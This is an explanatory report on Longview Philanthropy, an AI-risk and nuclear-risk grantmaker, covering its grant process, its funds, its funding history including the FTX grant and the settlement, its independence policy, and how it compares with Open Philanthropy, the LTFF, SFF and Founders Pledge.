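# Longview Philanthropy's place among Open Philanthropy and the other effective altruism funders

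## What does Longview do, and who else funds the same work?

Longview Philanthropy is a nonprofit that advises wealthy people on giving money to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, especially those caused by artificial intelligence (AI). It also manages several funds. Longview is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways to help others. It draws especially on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks today because people not yet born may vastly outnumber everyone now alive.

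Longview Philanthropy commits to counting future generations equally with the living in *Grantmaking*, a public account of its principles and methods, and calls its approach risk-neutral. A risk-neutral donor values a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives as much as the certainty of saving 100, and so can accept many failures for one large success. Donors can want the same grants without sharing the longtermist premise because, as Longview points out, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would kill people who are alive today.

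Natalie Cargill founded Longview in 2018. Cargill previously practised as a barrister at Serjeants' Inn Chambers in London, according to Longview Philanthropy's staff biography, *Natalie Cargill*. An older profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Longview Philanthropy*, lists Cargill as president and founder, but by late November 2026 the staff list in Longview Philanthropy's *About* gave only the title of founder. Simran Dhaliwal, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, is the chief executive, and Katie Hearsum is president and oversees operations.

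Longview makes its grants through two programmes. Michael Aird directs the AI programme, which had ten staff in late November 2026. The programme has grown fast since 2025, when Longview announced a new service for AI donors and had two people on its AI grantmaking team. Its staff work on subjects including American AI policy, protecting AI systems against theft and sabotage, ways of verifying how others use computing power, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally.

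Carl Robichaud directs the nuclear weapons programme. Robichaud had led nuclear security grantmaking for more than a decade at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large American foundation, and was due to start full-time at Longview in September 2022. The programme had no fixed budget then; Longview planned to increase spending as it found more good grants. *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes three kinds of work that the programme supports: research that prepares proposals for when politicians want them, unofficial talks between major powers when official diplomacy has stalled, and training for technical experts who may go into government. Longview also founded a consortium for nuclear grants with Founders Pledge and a third funder, PAX sapiens. The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, and the promising ones requested over $68 million in total. By the Carnegie Corporation's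 count, the consortium funded 12 projects for a total of $5.44 million, about 8% of the amount requested in the promising applications. Longview also makes grants in a third area, biosecurity, but has no separate programme for it.

### One grant from start to finish

Suppose a small research group wants $100,000 to study how one country could check what another is doing in its AI data centres. The group and the sum are invented, but the steps are the ones Longview Philanthropy describes.

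A group first has to get onto a longlist, which Longview's researchers compile with help from a network of outside experts. Longview sometimes holds a competition instead. Its *Request for Proposals* invited applications for work on digital minds until 24 July 2026, with typical project grants between $50,000 and $2 million and separate fellowships for individuals.

If the group looks promising, Longview investigates it in two stages. In the first, staff work out what they would need to know before recommending the grant: what its biggest effects would be, which premises the case for it rests on, how competent the people are, why the project might fail, whether it could do harm, and what would happen if Longview recommended nothing. In the second, they try to answer those questions and any new ones, set the budget, and write down concrete predictions. For this group, staff might predict a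 30% chance that a government agency tests one of its methods within two years.

At least two members of the team must then regard the opportunity as exceptional, but a grant can go ahead without general agreement among the staff. The donor provides the next check. Longview sends donors a written report with the main evidence, the predictions, a plan for monitoring the grant, the best case against making it, and the reasons for recommending it anyway.

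Once the donor approves, Longview examines the group's governance and legal registration and asks about any large upcoming changes. The money may come from the donor's own foundation, from a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose holder recommends where the money goes), or from one of Longview's funds. The group signs a confirmation of receipt and agrees to answer later questions. At regular check-ins, staff compare the results with their expectations and ask whether they would make the same grant again. Renewing a grant requires a new investigation.

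In June 2026, Longview Philanthropy's job advertisement *US AI Policy Grantmaker* allowed for "very brief and rapid investigations and writeups where warranted". Longview also wanted recruits who would practise what it calls active grantmaking, such as persuading an existing organisation to start a new team or headhunting a founder for a new one. A grantmaker who does this has helped to create the project they are assessing, which makes the written case against it more important and probably harder to write.

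### Two routes for the money

Donors can use Longview's research in two ways. They can read its recommendations and decide for themselves whether to make each grant, or they can give to a discretionary fund, a pool of money that Longview's grantmakers spend without asking donors to approve each grant. The fund is faster because the money is already available when an opportunity turns up, but its donors give up their veto and rely on the staff's judgement.

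The main example on the AI side is the Frontier AI Fund, which Longview launched in the last quarter of 2024 to support research, engineering, communications and advocacy that might shape the development and regulation of the most advanced AI systems. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* page. That is an average of a little over $600,000 per organisation, with nearly $9 million still unspent. Longview later removed the amounts raised and paid out from the page but kept the number of organisations.

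Longview Philanthropy offers different services depending on how much a donor gives. Donors who give over $1 million a year get the full service, which includes private teaching on the risks, introductions to experts and other philanthropists, grant recommendations, checks on grantees, and reports on results. In 2025, a new service lowered the minimum for AI donors to $100,000 a year, for people who already accept the case for funding work on AI risk. They get the AI team's top recommendations and access to the Frontier AI Fund, but not the full advisory service. Smaller donors could give to the Emerging Challenges Fund until it closed to new donations in 2026. The advice is free to donors because other donors, including Open Philanthropy, have paid Longview's operating costs.

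Donors above the $100,000 line can also get information that the public cannot. In its review of 2025, Longview Philanthropy explained that it sends its private funds' reports directly to donors instead of publishing them, so that those funds can support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". The private funds at that time were the Frontier AI Fund, a Digital Sentience Fund and a private version of the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. A prospective donor of more than $100,000 can ask for the Frontier AI Fund's first report. The fund's public page gives the number of organisations it supported, 18, but not their names. Confidentiality may well help grantees that work on politically delicate subjects, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the fund by its grants.

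Under its independence policy in force in late November 2026, Longview Philanthropy does not accept donations from companies with a direct commercial interest in its areas of work, including frontier AI developers. It also refuses donations from those companies' founders, their board members and the foundations they control. The policy does not mention ordinary employees. No donor may direct Longview's evaluations or its choice of subjects.

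### The other funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. For most of its history it worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). Its staff pick causes they consider important, neglected and tractable, and divide the money among several moral outlooks. Between 2014 and the renaming, it directed more than $4 billion across all its causes, according to its press release (2025). It has also turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join, so it now offers wealthy people something close to what Longview offers them.

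The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) spent donations made through EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its managers spent less than half their time on grantmaking and mostly did other work in the field, such as research or running organisations. They saw this as an advantage because it gave them first-hand knowledge of the work, but in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) they announced that they were stepping back and closing the fund. According to EA Funds, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and plans to make grants typically below $150,000.

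Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, supplies most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, advised on its only 2025 round, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In outline, each recommender in the S-Process (the "S" stands for simulation) ranks the projects, and a funder decides how much weight to give each recommender. A project can therefore win money because one recommender strongly favors it, even without majority support. For 2026, SFF expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million and planned to announce the results in the autumn.

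Entrepreneurs who join Founders Pledge promise to donate a share of what they earn when they sell their companies. Founders Pledge then advises them on where to give it. Open Philanthropy supported this work with $5.2 million in 2018, according to its *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)*. By March 2026, more than 2,000 members had pledged over $12 billion and donated more than $1.8 billion to charities of all kinds, according to Founders Pledge's *Give more, better*. Members choose where their own gifts go, but Founders Pledge also runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which spends money on present threats, and a Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests its money and may hold it for decades.

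Giving What We Can, best known for its pledge to donate at least 10% of one's income, also assesses grantmakers and allocates small donors' money to the ones its researchers trust. From 2023 its Risks and Resilience Fund relied on two grantmakers, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, both of which are now closing. Giving What We Can announced in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it had begun to evaluate Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, with results due by December, and would assess other grantmakers in early 2027.

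### Whose money pays for what?

Because so many funders work in this field, a project that one donor pays for might have gone ahead without that donor. A grant's counterfactual is what would have happened without it, especially whether another funder would have paid. Fungibility is the tendency of one funder's grant to free another funder's money for something else.

In the invented example, a donor whom Longview advises gives the research group the full $100,000. Without the donor, a larger funder would have given the group $60,000 and nobody would have supplied the rest, so the donor has added $40,000 to the group's budget. The larger funder still has its $60,000. If it gives that money to a second AI safety group, the field gains $100,000, though not all of it goes where the donor intended. If it buys malaria nets instead, AI safety gains $40,000 and the donor has in effect paid for $60,000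 worth of nets.

The least certain number in any such calculation is the $60,000, which is a guess about a hypothetical decision. Longview tries to improve the guess by requiring applicants, as it did in the digital minds round, to explain what they would do without the money. It also looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full, and for those that can accept money only from certain donors, such as donors in a particular country. In 2025 it told prospective donors that gaps of this sort can make an extra donation "several times more valuable than funding from existing donors". It published no calculation with that claim, and it hoped to attract money from the people it was addressing.

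Longview also argues that a grant can be worth making because it gives a group more than one donor, a benefit the calculation above leaves out. If the larger funder would otherwise have paid all $100,000, the donor's gift adds nothing to the group's budget, but the group no longer depends on a single funder's opinion of it.

Funders can also agree on how to share the cost of a grant. In 2026, Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, set up Lightcone Commons, a series of grant rounds that uses the S-process with several funders, including Tallinn and Moskovitz. According to *Closing the LTFF*, when more than one of them wants to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If two funders wanted to support the invented group and one was giving away three times as much as the other, the larger funder would pay $75,000 and the smaller $25,000,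 and neither could save money by waiting for the other to pay first.

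## Who has paid for Longview, before and after FTX collapsed?

Longview needs money to give away and money to cover its own operating costs. The largest known grant to Longview in 2022 was $15 million from the FTX Future Fund, for Longview to give away. Since late 2023, the largest known grants to Longview have come from Open Philanthropy and have paid for operating costs. There is little public evidence of who funded Longview between its founding in 2018 and the end of 2021.

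### The Future Fund's $15 million

The founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had promised a fortune to charity, as Kahn reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022). FTX's charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By mid-2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its first public update (2022). Of this, $15 million, or about 11%, went to Longview for its "independent grantmaking" on nuclear weapons policy, global priorities research (academic work on how to do the most good with limited resources) and other longtermist subjects.

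The Future Fund's staff chose the $15 million grant to Longview themselves. They made other grants through an open call for applications and through more than 100 outsiders with their own budgets. The staff had expected other funders to pay for most of the best staff-chosen grants anyway, and after a few months they still thought so. If that was true of Longview, the grant made less difference than its size suggests, but the Future Fund published no estimate for individual grants. It also worked with Longview Media on prizes for blog writing, and put $900,000 into them.

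Open Philanthropy gave far less that year. In April 2022 it recommended $500,000 over two years for Carl Robichaud's nuclear grantmaking, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* (2022). It is unclear from the description whether the money was for Robichaud's salary, grants or both.

It is harder to establish how much of the $15 million reached Longview. The Effective Altruism Forum's profile, *Longview Philanthropy*, stated in July 2022 that Longview had received the money, but cited only the Future Fund's own list of grants. The accounts of the charity that held Longview's money at the time are better evidence.

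### Effective Ventures and the FTX estate

Effective Ventures was a fiscal sponsor, a charity that houses separate projects so that they don't need their own legal entities. It was made up of two linked charities, one British and one American, and Longview became a joint project of both in January 2022. Giving What We Can and EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, were already Effective Ventures projects, so three of the funders in this field shared a legal parent.

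Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) lists Longview's fund separately. In its first six months there, the fund took in £12.46 million and spent £6.89 million, which left £5.57 million. At early 2022 exchange rates, $15 million was worth between about £11 million and £12.5 million. Full payment is therefore plausible, and would mean that little of the fund's income came from other donors. But no published document confirms it. The accounts do not name the fund's donors, and some of the income could be money that Longview brought with it when it joined.

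FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The bankruptcy estate could try to recover money that charities had already received, to repay FTX's creditors. The British charity set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money it still held, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and properly to protect the charity's assets.

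The Charity Commission was more critical of how the charity had handled conflicts of interest. One trustee was the chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The charity began requiring new trustees to declare such ties only in October 2022. The Commission found no evidence of any unmanaged conflict over the FTX money, and both trustees resigned during its inquiry. Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including the leaders of its sponsored projects, had known of the fraud. Longview was one of those projects at the time.

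Both charities settled with the estate. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, they paid a total of $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503, which leaves $22.54 million for the American one. If each charity repaid what it had received, most of a $15 million grant must have come through the American charity.

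The estate therefore got back a sum equal to whatever part of Longview's grant passed through Effective Ventures in 2022. Effective Ventures published no breakdown by project. It said only that the settlement money came either from FTX originally or from other donors who knew of its new use and supported it. Longview's unspent FTX money may have gone into the settlement while another donor covered what Longview had already spent, but that is a guess. It is also unclear whether any organisation with a grant from Longview had to give money back.

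### Longview after the collapse

Longview does not appear to have published a statement about the collapse or its own grant. The best account of its work in the following months is a short passage in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). During that year, Longview deepened its relationships with "key donors", sought new ones through the media and private events, and worked on its internal processes. The trustees also reported that every project affected by FTX's bankruptcy had changed its plans or found other funding, but they did not say which Longview had done.

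Open Philanthropy, the obvious source of replacement money, was reconsidering its own spending. Its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced a temporary pause on most new longtermist grants, with exceptions for urgent cases and for core grantees whose work would otherwise suffer harmful disruption. Its *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited people who had lost Future Fund money to apply for funding for work on AI risk, biosecurity and building the longtermist community. It did not list nuclear weapons policy or global priorities research, the two subjects that the Future Fund had named in its grant to Longview. None of Open Philanthropy's published descriptions of its grants to Longview mentions replacing FTX money.

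In November 2023 the British charity's trustees decided to turn all their projects into independent organisations and expected to wind the charity down in 2025 or later. Longview completed its separation on 1 February 2024, and Giving What We Can followed on 31 August. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure*, the name now covers two legally separate nonprofits with their own boards, Longview Inc. Ltd in Britain and Longview Philanthropy USA Inc.

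The shared parent had also complicated outside scrutiny. Giving What We Can evaluated Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023, while both organisations still belonged to Effective Ventures. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) declared this as a conflict of interest. It also declared a more direct conflict, because Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose its grants and written its public reports. Giving What We Can stopped writing the reports partway through the evaluation, and it ended up recommending the fund. The separation removed the legal tie, but the evaluation remains one of the few outside assessments of Longview's grantmaking.

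### Open Philanthropy's grants

In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's grants database had ten entries for Longview, some of which combined several grants. The table lists them by date. An asterisk marks a date inferred from the entry's position in the database, which runs from newest to oldest.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Carl Robichaud's nuclear grantmaking | $500,000 |
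| November 2022 | Expert event on far-UVC light, which may disinfect air in occupied rooms | $60,000 |
| January 2023 | Philosophy research by Kacper Kowalczyk | $74,557 |
| 2023* | Early planning for a film | $57,500 |
| 2023* | Support for Richard Chappell, a philosopher | $47,500 |
| 2023 | Second far-UVC event | $165,000 |
| 2023* | AI policy work with the OECD | $770,076 |
| From December 2023 | Operating costs (four grants) | $4,020,258 |
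| By October 2024* | Research and education on effective giving (two grants) | $595,426 |
| October 2024 | Operating costs | $15,961,273 |

The entries add up to about $22.3 million, 90% of it for operating costs. Most of the remaining grants paid for particular people or projects. The largest, worth €720,000 at the time, supported work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, on policies that might reduce existential risk from AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy — AI Policy Development at the OECD*.

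Open Philanthropy's operating support for Longview began with £900,000, or about $1.1 million, in *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (2023)* (2023). Three more grants brought the total to $4.0 million by August 2024. Two months later, Open Philanthropy recommended a single grant of almost four times that total. It first published the grant as $15,162,840 and later raised the figure by about $800,000.

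Open Philanthropy's earliest dated support for Longview's operating costs came in December 2023, two months before Longview became independent. This timing suggests that Open Philanthropy was not paying Longview's staff directly for most of 2022 and 2023. Private donors presumably paid most of the salaries until that support began, but neither they nor Longview has published the amounts.

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, the database showed no grant to Longview after October 2024. It is unclear whether a renewal followed in 2026. The description of the October 2024 grant gives no end date, so the support may have lapsed, or the grant may have covered several years and still been running.

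### What the independence policy covers

Longview bans donations from AI companies and industry bodies. How much protection the ban gives depends on what counts as a donation to Longview.

Suppose the founder of a frontier AI company wants to fund safety research. Under the policy, Longview would have to refuse the founder's money for its own salaries or for the Frontier AI Fund. But the founder could read one of Longview's recommendations and give directly to the research group through a personal foundation. Longview treats this as an ordinary way for donors to give, and it would receive none of the money. The policy as worded does not forbid such a gift, and it does not specify whether Longview would accept the founder as a client.

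There is a reasonable case for allowing such gifts, because the founder would be paying for safety work and Longview's budget would not depend on the founder's goodwill. But advisers may still want to please a client who pays them nothing, especially one who might give tens of millions of dollars on their advice. A stricter policy would cover advice as well as donations, or at least require Longview to disclose which clients have ties to AI companies.

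The policy's list of people also omits shareholders, though it names founders and board members. This matters for Longview's largest known backer, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* (2024) lists the $15 million operating grant among the foundation's own, so the money came from Good Ventures on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Good Ventures reportedly holds shares in Anthropic, a leading AI developer. If it does, it stands to gain or lose from regulation that some of Longview's grantees work on, but the shareholding alone would not make its donations ineligible under the policy.

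Moskovitz helped found Facebook, now called Meta, which develops advanced AI models. Read literally, Longview's rule against money from the founders of frontier AI companies, and from foundations they control, would therefore exclude Good Ventures. Longview may not count Meta as a frontier AI company, or may not apply the rule to founders who left long ago. The published policy is undated, so Longview may also have adopted it after October 2024. If the rule does cover Moskovitz, Longview can no longer accept money from Good Ventures, so it would help if Longview explained how it applies the rule.

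The policy also bars donors from directing Longview's evaluations or choice of subjects, but they can still choose what to fund. Open Philanthropy's grants for the OECD project and the far-UVC events each paid for a specific piece of work, and money offered for one subject makes it easier for Longview to do more on it. This is normal in philanthropy and does not break the rule, but it still gives donors' preferences some influence on Longview's work.

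### Relying on one large backer

A funder that pays for staff has more potential influence than one that pays for a single project. If Coefficient Giving disliked a grant that Longview planned to recommend, Longview's staff might hesitate even without any interference, because their salaries could depend on the next renewal of its funding. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect from outside because Longview does not publish the grants it decided against.

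Losing the funder is a separate risk. Open Philanthropy supplied most of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s funding in the year to June 2023, and the charity described this risk in its accounts for that year. Its trustees worked closely with several of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers and expected "ample warning" if it decided to stop supporting a project. That would be better than what happened with FTX, whose money disappeared within days, but a warning only gives an organisation time to find other donors or shrink in an orderly way. Longview took on this risk itself when it left Effective Ventures.

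Longview's public answer to both worries is its independence policy and its other backers. The Forum profile, *Longview Philanthropy*, names Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert as donors to its operations, alongside Open Philanthropy and several unnamed philanthropists and foundations. Rockefeller also sits on the board of Longview's American organisation. Board members legitimately oversee the organisation, so when a donor is on the board, it is harder to distinguish that oversight from the influence the policy rules out.

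Longview also has an advisory board. In late November 2026 its members were Louis Salkind, president of the Bright Horizon Foundation; Luke Ding, an investor and philanthropist; and Taryn Jensen of the Giving Pledge, a campaign for billionaires to give away most of their wealth. Longview does not identify them as donors to its operations.

Longview has argued that its grantees are safer with more than one donor. The same is true of Longview, though how much each backer gives matters more than how many there are. Five named individuals could keep much of the staff employed after a withdrawal by Coefficient Giving if together they paid half of Longview's costs, but not if they paid a twentieth. Longview has not published what share its backers pay.

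## How do Longview and the other funders divide the work?

Longview mainly serves people who can give at least $100,000 a year, and its staff usually look for projects instead of waiting for applications. Other funders accept small donations or consider applications from strangers. The table compares five grantmakers as of late 2026.

| Funder | Whose money | Grant size | How projects get in | What it publishes |
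|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview | Mostly major donors | Typically $50,000 to $2 million in its 2026 digital minds round | Staff research, with occasional open calls | Little about its private funds |
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | Very wide: $47,500 to $16.0 million in its entries for Longview alone | Mostly staff research, with some open calls | A database, though not of every grant |
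| LTFF (closed in 2026) | Donors of any size and Open Philanthropy | A little over $40,000 on average | Open applications | A grants database |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donors of any size | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | Open applications | A database, with quarterly reports planned |
| SFF | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | $15,950 to $2.0 million in 2025 | Open applications with deadlines | Most recommendations, with amounts |

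### A public fund with Giving What We Can

Longview's closest partnership was with Giving What We Can. In August 2022, *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Sim and Kit, 2022) introduced a joint fund for the general public. Giving What We Can had proposed the fund and asked Longview to choose the grants. The philosopher William MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, and the partners expected longtermism to become much more popular. At best, they hoped the fund might grow as much as GiveWell, which recommends global health charities and was already directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

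The fund looked for organisations whose case most donors could understand, and for those that would benefit from having many donors. The LTFF already served donors who knew the field well and would support an unknown researcher. The funders discussed this division of work before the fund opened. People at Open Philanthropy liked the plan when Giving What We Can consulted them, and EA Funds had considered starting its own "Legible Longtermism Fund" but lacked the staff.

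Nuño Sempere, commenting on the announcement, suspected that the best projects might be too hard to explain to the public. Another commenter replied that good grantmakers could pass such projects to other funders. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds thought the LTFF and FTX's regranting programme were already good options for them. FTX collapsed three months later, so only the LTFF remained of the two.

Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) announced the fund's first four grants that December, which came to only $175,000. The fund did not take applications then. By Longview Philanthropy's figures, it gave about $730,000 in 2023 and $1.29 million in 2024, by which time it was called the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF). More than half of the 2024 money went to six European civil society groups that were helping to draft a code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The groups needed money quickly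 and had to show that no single interest group was paying for their advice.

Longview was still asking for donations to its Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) in November 2025, but closed the fund to new money less than a year later. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) put that year's contributions at $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, or about $690 each. By the time it closed, the fund had granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. Longview explained that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention, and that its "comparative advantage lies in advising major donors". It planned a last round of grants and a final report for late 2026.

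The explanation is plausible because the ECF's 2025 income was about 3% of the $50 million or more that Longview directed that year, and the fund owed public reports to thousands of people. But Longview's private funds can't easily replace it for groups that want to prove their independence from rich donors, because all the donors to those funds are rich.

### The 2023 evaluation

Giving What We Can examined both the ECF and the LTFF in 2023 to decide where its own Risks and Resilience Fund should send money. According to its *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it spent about 10 researcher-days (two people for one working week) on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

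According to Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, the evaluators read almost the full case for several ECF grants, but had only what Longview had told donors about the others. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations, with some sensitive details anonymised. The evaluators had limited expertise in catastrophic risks, and Giving What We Can was judging a fund that it had helped to create and publicise.

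Within those limits, the evaluators viewed Longview's work favorably. Its network of advisers was larger than they had expected, and its staff ranked opportunities against each other. For one ECF grant that the evaluators checked closely, Longview had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and made later funding depend on the first year's results. An older grant, made outside the ECF, included forecasts of the recipient's performance, and the evaluators found from public information that the recipient had met or exceeded them.

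The evaluators also found that some investigations were much thinner than others, and at least one barely discussed how large the grant should be. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. Unlike the LTFF, Longview had no fixed score that a project had to reach. It argued that it made few enough grants to compare them directly, and the evaluators accepted this. They saw just one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then left unfunded, so they learned little about how it rejects projects. The public reports also left out the case against each grant, and Townsend mostly blamed Giving What We Can for this.

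The LTFF had strong applicants and a sound basic process, but it was slow to answer applicants and recorded too little of its reasoning. Its managers had struggled to keep up with a sharp rise in applications. The evaluators thought Longview's process needed less improvement, but they did not conclude that its grants did more good per dollar.

They expected a donation to the LTFF to be more likely to pay for something nobody else would fund. A donation to the ECF was more likely to free up money for Open Philanthropy or Longview's clients. Townsend did not count this against the ECF, because those funders could spend the money on other good projects.

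Giving What We Can found no clear reason to give an extra dollar to one fund rather than the other. It recommended both and planned to give each half of the Risks and Resilience Fund's budget. An equal split was sensible given the inconclusive evidence, but it doesn't show that the two funds were equally good.

### The LTFF closes

Longview and the LTFF worked in parallel, and there appears to be no public record of a grant they made together. Open Philanthropy helped to finance both. It recommended two grants totalling $5,026,513 to EA Funds, partly for running costs and partly for the LTFF and a sister fund to give away.

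The LTFF had given away about ten times as much as the ECF by the time its managers closed it in 2026. One manager gave the reasons for the closure in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, while noting that the others might disagree. Few funders had worked on AI safety when the LTFF began in 2017, but several now had large programmes. The managers also had other projects that seemed more valuable. Some of the grants that most excited this manager, such as those to individuals, companies or groups working close to politics, also created legal work and risk for the LTFF's parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

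The managers set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining money for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, the multi-funder grant rounds that one of them had started. The other $0.9 million or so was for the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in August 2026. The new fund has a different name so that its team will have to earn its own reputation.

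The two teams disagree about the merits of full-time grantmakers. The departing manager argued that they find it harder to back good ideas that are unpopular. EA Funds gave the new Transformative AI Fund full-time staff because it credits the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund mainly to a full-time head and a strong team. The new fund doesn't yet have enough of a record to show which view is right. It is also narrower than either of the closing funds, since it supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI.

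### SFF works in parallel

SFF's method differs from Longview's at almost every step. In SFF's S-Process, a recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar to each applicant would do, and how that value changes as the grant grows.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a recommender has $150,000 to allocate. The recommender values each dollar for a small laboratory at 10 points up to $100,000 and 4 points after that, and each dollar for a think tank at 6 points. The laboratory therefore gets $100,000 and the think tank gets $50,000. The funder, Tallinn, makes similar estimates about the recommenders, which determine how much money each one directs. The software simulates many ways of delegating the money. Recommenders can revise their numbers after talking to each other, and in 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

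For 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's estimates. It also divided the real recommenders into a main group of six and two groups of three, one concerned with fairness and the other with freedom. The freedom group supplied $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 recommended for PIBBSS, a research organisation, and the main group supplied the other $12,000. A committee that required a majority might well have given PIBBSS much less.

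SFF and Longview have supported some of the same organisations. METR, which tests what AI models can do, received $220,000 from Longview's ECF in 2023, and SFF recommended $548,000 for it in 2025. Both funders have also supported FAR.AI, a safety research group, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. These grants came in different years, and neither funder appears to have published any record of joint grants or of exchanging research. The overlap may only mean that both funders know the same small field.

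SFF can work with other donors without negotiating with them. It recommended $9.7 million of its 2025 money, or 28%, as matching pledges, which recipients can collect only if they raise money elsewhere. METR's pledge was worth up to $428,000. At a one-to-one rate, a Longview client who gave METR $428,000 would release the same amount from Tallinn, for a total of $856,000. SFF also reserves the right to show applications to other funders. There is no public sign that Longview has used either the matching pledges or the shared applications.

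### Nuclear policy and Founders Pledge

The best public record of Longview sharing grants comes from its nuclear programme. Longview began looking for nuclear grants in December 2021 because the MacArthur Foundation, an American funder, was leaving the field. Longview says MacArthur had supplied roughly half of all philanthropic money for nuclear security. The first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington policy organisation, mainly for work on policies that make a conflict less likely to escalate to nuclear war.

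Longview originally hoped to give away up to $10 million through its nuclear security programme. In December 2022, a month after FTX's bankruptcy, it changed this to an amount "to be determined as we seek new funders" (Kit 2022, *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*). The update does not name a lost donor, but the FTX Future Fund's $15 million grant to Longview was partly for nuclear policy. Open Philanthropy's $500,000 for the programme was a twentieth of the original target, so Longview needed other donors.

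In April 2025, Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and an anonymous donor promised up to $10.2 million through a consortium to reduce nuclear dangers. Carnegie organised the group and committed up to $4 million of that over two years, according to its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025). Applicants send one proposal to the whole group, but each funder keeps full control over its own reviews and decisions, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*.

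Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund pays for work to make large catastrophes less likely, limit their damage, and spot new risks early. Its remit therefore overlaps with all of Longview's main subjects, and it might seem a natural partner for joint grants.

Longview and Founders Pledge share a call for proposals, but no joint grant between them appears to be public, in nuclear policy or elsewhere. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), Longview helped to pay for ten of the 12 projects, each time with Carnegie, PAX sapiens or both. Founders Pledge supported one project with Carnegie but not Longview, a $440,000 award to the mediation charity Inter Mediate.

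The ten awards with Longview's name on them are worth $4.5 million, or 84% of the total. Carnegie did not publish how much each funder paid, so Longview's own share could be far smaller.

### How good is the evidence of coordination?

Outside nuclear policy, the best evidence of coordination comes from the 2023 evaluation, and most of it is indirect. The evaluators saw references to Longview and another funder agreeing to support the same project and setting the amounts together. They also saw signs that Longview and another funder had shared some of their private reasoning with each other. Another funder had referred the ECF grant that the evaluators checked closely, and Longview discussed it with the recipient's previous funder. The evaluators were confident that Longview talked to other funders but warned that they had not checked any detailed example of coordination.

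Longview had also calculated its recommended amount for the older grant in a way meant to stop funders from waiting for each other to pay. This is the right problem to work on, but Longview had removed the calculation from the documents it shared, so outsiders could not tell whether it divided the cost fairly or whether the other funders had agreed to it.

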